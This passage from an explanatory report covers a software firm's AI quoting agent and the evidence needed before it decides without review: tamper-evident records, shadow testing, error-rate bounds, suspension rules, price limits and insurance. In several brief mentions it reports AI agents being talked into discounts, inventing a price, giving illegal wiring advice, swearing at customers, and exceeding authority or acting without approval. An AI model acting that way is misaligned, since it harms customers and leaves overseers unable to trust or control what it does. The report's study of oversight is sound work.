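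Public standards are at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way. They also ask about non-repudiation, which means that whoever authorized an action can't plausibly deny it later. The paper sets no requirements, and the first project would cover only agents used inside organisations, where a company can control the systems involved. The paper drew over 600 formal responses. A conference session on 10 November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), is due to cover NIST's next steps.

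If the software firm's customer had paid through AP2, the mandates could prove that the customer agreed to pay $18,000 for a data-export feature, but not that $18,000 was the list price or that the customer had received good advice about which export to buy. A mandate for the mistaken $12,000 price would also have passed every check.

### Protecting the record and deciding how long to keep it

A customer has good reason to distrust a record that the firm could have edited. A common protection is for each entry to include a hash of the one before it, so that changing an old entry breaks the match with the next one. The firm could still rebuild the whole chain, so someone outside the firm needs to keep a recent hash. The customer's own copy of the email serves part of this purpose, as Moffatt's screenshot did against Air Canada. The chain can't show that an entry was true when it was written,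 so it would also preserve the salesperson's record of a conversation with an engineer that never happened.

TinyFish reports that Visa requires companies to keep order confirmations for 120 days. Under that rule, the firm could delete its record of the 1 June quote at the end of September, perhaps a few weeks after the customer first complained. Moffatt's dispute lasted much longer, from a chat in November 2022 to a ruling in 2024. In England, a customer generally has six years to sue for breach of contract, so a firm there has reason to keep the essential parts of a record at least that long.

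The firm has less reason to keep everything. The agent may have opened the customer's whole account to prepare one quote, including names, complaints and payment details unrelated to the price. The firm could delete that material after a few months and keep only what it needs to answer the customer's four questions. When several companies need to match their records, Stuff's article suggests a short-lived reference number that contains no name or account number.

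A firm can also delete a message and keep only its hash, which is enough to check a copy that the customer produces later. This protects privacy only if nobody can guess the original. If the firm has 4,000 possible prices and stores a plain hash of the price alone, anyone who knows the list can hash all 4,000 and see which one matches. AP2 has a rule for how merchants sign checkouts to prevent such guessing.

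### When the record proves the firm wrong

Suppose the firm had sent the $12,000 quote and then refused to honour it. The record would show that the current price list had $18,000, that the agent used an old quote instead, and that the salesperson approved the email after four seconds. All of this would be strong evidence for the customer. Similarly, DEWR used Deloitte's letter to the Department of Finance against Deloitte, citing it when demanding its money back.

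A firm might therefore prefer to keep as few records as possible. A court may punish a firm for deleting records once it expects a dispute, but a firm that never kept them is at less risk. Whether keeping few records saves money depends on how often the firm is in the wrong. Suppose it faces 100 claims of $6,000 each, and 20 are justified. With good records, it pays those 20 in full, for a total of $120,000. Without them, it can't tell which claims are justified, and if it settles each for half, it pays $300,000.

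With these invented figures, records pay off as long as fewer than half of the claims are justified. A firm would save money by keeping no records if most claims against it were justified, so customers with enough bargaining power should ask for a record in the contract instead of relying on the firm's self-interest.

The record also helps the firm find other customers affected by the same mistake. If the agent used an outdated price list for 40 quotes, a search for that version will find all 40, including any that overcharged customers who haven't noticed.

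## When there is enough evidence to let the agent decide

The software firm can use the case record to justify individual quotes. To stop reviewing the agent's quotes, it also needs a track record, which it can start building before the agent sends anything.

### Building a track record

In *shadow operation*, the agent works on real cases while a person still makes the decisions. When a customer asks for a data export, the agent and a salesperson each prepare a quote. The salesperson sends hers, and somebody then compares the two. The system must hide the agent's quote from her until she has sent her own, because seeing a $12,000 draft might lead her to lower her price, and the two quotes would then agree more often than they should.

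The firm could also test the agent on old requests, which is much faster. eesel AI's *How to automate refund requests with AI*, a guide from a company that sells such tools, tells support teams never to skip this step. A firm with 2,000 old quotes might get through them in a day. But the firm has to hide everything it recorded after each request arrived, or the agent may find the quote that the firm sent. Old requests work well for checking whether the agent uses the right price list. Delivery dates are harder to check this way, because few firms can reconstruct which engineers were free on a particular day two years ago.

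Once the agent sends quotes without review, a salesperson should still recheck a random sample. Relying on complaints would miss most quotes that are too low, because customers rarely complain about them.

### What counts as an error

A price that comes from a list is easy to score. If the list price is $18,000 and the agent quotes $17,500, the agent is wrong, even if a salesperson would have been happy with $17,500.

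Custom work has no list price to compare the agent's prices with, so the firm needs to know how far its own people disagree. It could have two salespeople price the same request separately. If they choose $17,000 and $19,000, a price of $18,200 from the agent is not an error, but $12,000 is. Before it sees the agent's prices, the firm should set a limit on how large a difference it will accept, or it will be tempted to choose one that the agent meets.

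If two salespeople differ by more than that tolerance on 15% of requests, the firm doesn't yet have a pricing policy for the agent to follow, so it can't meaningfully test whether the agent's error rate is below 1%. It can still test whether the agent agrees with the salespeople as closely as they agree with each other, although an agent that does will also repeat any mistake they share.

Sometimes a person and the agent disagree because the person knows something the agent doesn't. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes agents that diagnose problems in a commercial recommendation system and draft changes for an operator to approve. The developers kept the approval step partly because some diagnoses made sense but broke business rules that the agent couldn't see. Operators also considered facts missing from the agent's instructions, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze. The software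 firm should count such cases as errors, because the agent would have sent the wrong quote regardless of who was to blame for the missing fact.

### How many quotes are enough

If the agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it gets all *n* independent quotes right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After no errors, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains this formula for medical trials. For more than about 30 quotes, the bound is close to 3/*n*. With one error, it rises to about 4.7/*n*.

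Reviewing each quote for $25 saves money if the agent's error rate is above 0.69%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the firm needs about 430 quotes without an error, or about 680 with one error. At 20 quotes a month, that would take nearly two years without an error, or nearly three with one.

These figures assume that the firm notices every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that "zero events detected" means little unless one considers how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the firm's checkers catch only 60% of wrong quotes, the firm needs about 720 quotes with no detected errors, which takes three years.

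Good agents can also easily fail this test. One with a true error rate of 0.3%, less than half the break-even rate, has only a 27% chance of getting through 430 quotes without a mistake. The firm would probably detect a bad agent much sooner, within five months, because an agent with a 3% error rate has about a 95% chance of making at least one mistake in its first 100 quotes.

A refund desk that handles 1,000 cases a day would have 430 cases before lunch. After ten days without an error, it could put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.03%, though some wrong refunds might take weeks to discover.

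Drug safety researchers face the same problem with rare side effects. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study designed to follow 1,250 patients over two years. If none had liver problems, the researchers could conclude that the true rate was below 2.4 in 1,000. They expected some patients to have liver problems regardless of the drug, so they added a comparison group. The software firm should likewise measure its salespeople's errors, because an agent that gets 1% of quotes wrong may make fewer errors than they do.

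Rare, costly decisions therefore stay with people partly because evidence of how well an agent makes them accumulates slowly. Even if the agent is excellent, the firm has no quick way to find out.

### When a clean record misleads

Some of the 430 quotes may not be independent. If 200 of them were renewals for the same ten customers, the agent could have made ten good decisions and repeated them. Quotes from the same month also share a price list, so they can all look good because the list is correct, and would all be wrong if it were outdated.

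The record also applies only to the version of the agent that produced it. In Andon Labs' shop simulations, Claude's conduct got better and then worse as new models came out, so a firm that switches models can't assume its old error rate still holds. Changing the prompt or adding a tool can matter as much. The firm could keep 200 difficult requests and run them again after each change. This would quickly catch a bad upgrade, but it doesn't replace the full record, because even if the new version gets all 200 right, the upper bound on its error rate is still 1.5%, more than twice the break-even rate.

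The firm could instead keep the same model until it has its 430 quotes. By then the model would be nearly two years old, while Andon Labs tested four versions of Claude Opus between February and July 2026 alone. Even an unchanged agent can get worse if the conditions it works in change. For example, the firm might launch a second export product, and the agent might start confusing it with the first. Browne Jacobson, a British law firm, lists changing conditions among the causes of "model drift", a decline in an AI product's performance over time.

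Shadow operation also doesn't test whether customers can talk the agent into a discount, because they reply to the salesperson's quote, not the agent's. Project Vend showed how quickly customers learn to ask for discounts once they know that asking works. A record of 430 honest customers is therefore little evidence of how the agent would handle a dishonest one. The firm can pay people to try to trick the agent, but it can't use their success rate to estimate how often real customers will try.

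The sample can also consist mostly of easy cases. Zowie, which sells refund automation, warns buyers that vendors almost always measure their automation rates mainly on simpler tickets. If custom work makes up 20% of the firm's quotes, 430 clean quotes include only 86 custom ones. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug researchers can apply the 3/*n* rule to subgroups. For the 86 custom quotes, the rule gives an upper bound of about 3.5% on the error rate. The firm sends four custom quotes a month, so it would need almost nine years to collect 430.

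A test can also give an agent more information than it will have in practice. *Read and Ignore* (2026), which tested ten models on public service tasks, cautions that good behaviour in a scenario with plenty of information doesn't show how an agent will behave when it has little. The software firm's agent might do well with long-standing customers but invent a price for one whose account record is nearly empty.

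Finally, an error rate counts a $50 mistake the same as a $1 million dispute. If rare disputes of that size raise the average loss to $11,000, the firm needs about 790 clean quotes instead of 430, and it still has almost no evidence about the disputes.

### Withdrawing permission

The firm should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the agent's permission to decide. Medical trials offer a model. *Safety and Tolerability of Lactobacillus reuteri DSM 17938* describes a probiotic trial in which the researchers set cut-offs for each type of harm and reported to a safety board after every ten participants. The trial would stop for a review if the numbers were too high. For the 30 people taking the probiotic, the cut-off was 29 cases of fever but only 3 of sepsis.

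The software firm could suspend the agent after two wrong quotes in 100 audited, or after a single error that could cost more than $10,000. The first condition would suspend an agent with a 3% error rate about 80% of the time. It would also suspend one with a 0.3% rate about 4% of the time, which seems acceptable.

Low volume also slows the gathering of evidence. If the firm audits a quarter of its 20 monthly quotes, it takes 20 months to reach 100 audited quotes. It would do better to audit every quote for the first few months after a change and reduce the share later. Suspending the agent should take less evidence than promoting it, since a wrongful suspension only adds some reviews.

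### Letting the agent decide within limits

The firm needs roughly 3 × *d* × *L* / *c* clean quotes before it lets the agent decide, where *d* is the share of errors a reviewer catches, *L* is the possible loss from a wrong quote and *c* is the cost of a review. A limit that reduces the possible loss therefore reduces the number of clean quotes needed in the same proportion.

| Loss per wrong quote | Break-even error rate | Error-free quotes needed | Time at 20 a month |
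|---|---|---|---|
| $11,000 | 0.38% | 790 | over 3 years |
| $6,000 | 0.69% | 430 | nearly 2 years |
| $1,800 | 2.3% | 130 | 6½ months |
| $500 | 8.3% | 35 | under 2 months |

A price band is one such limit. If the quoting system rejects anything outside $16,200 to $18,000, the agent can't undercharge for the $18,000 feature by more than $1,800, and about 130 clean quotes are enough evidence to let it decide. The band doesn't stop the agent from promising delivery in two weeks, so the firm should also restrict the agent to standard scopes, which are packages whose contents and delivery times people have already settled.

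Approved templates do the same for wording. The agent can choose between a firm offer and an estimate, then fill in the names and figures, but it can't write a new promise. It can still enter a wrong figure, so the firm needs the price check as well.

The usual limit on an agent's refunds is a spending cap. eesel AI recommends that the agent pay only small refunds on straightforward orders within policy and draft the rest for a person, and that the company raise the cap later. The cap should apply to the whole order, or a customer could get around a $50 cap by collecting a $200 refund in four parts. A daily cap also limits what the company loses if many people discover the same trick at once.

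Delaying a message gives people more time to stop it and redo it. If the firm holds each quote for an hour, somebody who notices that the price list is out of date can still stop the quotes in the queue. A limit of five quotes an hour would add protection. Neither measure helps unless somebody checks during that hour.

These limits let a company give the agent more authority in stages. Each stage needs its own evidence, since 130 clean quotes within a narrow price range don't show how the agent would handle a 30% discount.

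### Companies that changed an agent's authority

Companies rarely publish the measure that persuaded them to give an agent more authority. At One NZ, marketing staff review the customer groups an agent selects for campaigns, and they may give it more freedom as their confidence grows. The company has also gradually reduced human involvement in its network agents' actions. Sebastian and colleagues report that One NZ tests agents on small groups of customers to "validate outcomes", but they don't give an error rate that agents must meet.

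*RecSys Factory* reports only 16 trials over eight days and plans a wider rollout in which people still approve changes. Even if all 16 trials had been error-free, the upper bound on the error rate would have been about 17%.

Companies that took authority away from an agent usually did so after a public embarrassment. In 2024 the courier DPD disabled part of its customer service bot after it swore at customers and called DPD the worst delivery service in the world. Bunnings tightened controls on its assistant after it gave illegal wiring advice. Klarna cited lower quality when it brought back human staff, though it kept its assistant. One bad conversation can justify such a step because it proves that the agent can make that mistake, while a single good conversation can't rule the mistake out.

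### How insurers judge the evidence

An insurer has to estimate how often an agent will fail and how much each failure will cost, and it loses money if it guesses badly. Its terms are therefore a useful outside assessment of the agent's track record.

Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a reprinted Financial Times article, describes policies that the company launched at Lloyd's that year. The insurer first assesses the agent and pays for losses from its mistakes only if its performance falls below expectations, for example from 95% correct answers to 85%. The customer still bears the cost of the original 5% of errors. Armilla said it would have covered Air Canada's loss if the airline's chatbot had done worse than expected. That might have been hard to show if the chatbot had been wrong about bereavement fares from its first day.

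Armilla also tests models before offering cover and refuses some uses, including medical diagnosis, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Other insurers cover AI losses under a general policy, but only up to a small amount. A broker told the Financial Times that a $5 million policy might cover only $25,000 of AI losses, about the cost of four of the software firm's misquotes.

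Many insurers want to avoid the risk. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Together, they exclude claims for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, so they would rarely affect a dispute over a quote. Exclusions in professional liability policies matter more to the software firm, because those policies cover a client's financial losses. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that major insurers have sought approval for exclusions there too, some of which would bar any claim arising from AI.

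These exclusions suggest that insurers can't yet tell how many mistakes to expect from agents, but they don't show that agents make many. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are excluding AI from coverage faster than they are adding it. Her company wants to supply underwriters with the evidence they lack. A study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) found that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI sits in conventional policies that don't mention it, and called the risk "largely unpriced". PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) notes that some people in the industry dismiss such warnings as a way to sell new products.

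Insurers also worry about errors that aren't independent. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but would struggle if a fault in one widely used model produced thousands of claims at once, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. A software firm can't assess that risk from its own clean record.

Simulated tests can partly replace a track record. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, obtained insurance for them after 5,835 tests under an AIUC certification. If the agents had passed every test, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of 0.05% on their failure rate, but only for the kinds of failure the testers anticipated. From January 2027, the insurer Cowbell plans to cover smaller American businesses when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval, according to National Law Review's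 *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* reports that insurers are starting to distinguish supervised systems from autonomous ones, so a company that removes its approval step may find it harder to get cover.

### The case for moving sooner

A company that waits for proof before letting an agent decide may wait too long. Anthropic argues that its models can handle more freedom than users give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by Claude Code nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth and didn't jump with each new model, which suggests that people were slowly giving more work to models that could already do it. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation, that Claude Opus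 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

People make mistakes too. If salespeople get 2% of quotes wrong and the agent gets 1% wrong, having salespeople write 430 quotes instead of the agent leads to about four extra errors, which cost the firm $25,800. Agents are also improving quickly, so last year's record may understate how well today's agent performs.

The 95% standard is stricter than the cost formula requires. Suppose the firm starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* clean quotes, its average estimate of the error rate is 1/(*n* + 2), which reaches 0.69% after 142 quotes. A firm that cared only about its own average loss could stop reviewing after about seven months. That is reasonable when the firm risks only its own money, but harder to defend to a customer who bears part of the loss.

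Capability scores aren't enough evidence to let an agent decide, because they don't measure how reliably it makes the decision in question. METR's five-hour figure is for a 50% success rate, while the quoting agent needs to be right more than 99.3% of the time. Anthropic also warns that the figure isn't directly comparable with Claude Code's working times.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They measured whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with a reworded request, whether it can predict its own failures, and how bad those failures are. Their consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate on that task. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tries at every task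 scores 0.16, while one that always passes the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1.

Rabanser and colleagues also keep severity out of their overall score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. The models they tested are no longer the newest, so the gap may have narrowed. A company would still have to measure reliability on its own quotes.

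Waiting is also fairly cheap for the software firm. Reviewing 430 of the agent's quotes takes nearly two years and costs $10,750. If the agent's true error rate is 0.3%, those reviews prevent about $4,600 in losses, so the unnecessary caution costs the firm about $6,100. The refund desk would pay far more to review 1,000 cases a day, but it can gather its evidence in days.

If every quote waited overnight for approval and 2% of customers went elsewhere, the firm would lose another $46,000 over the same period. That is a good reason to review quotes the same day and to let the agent send the standard ones first.
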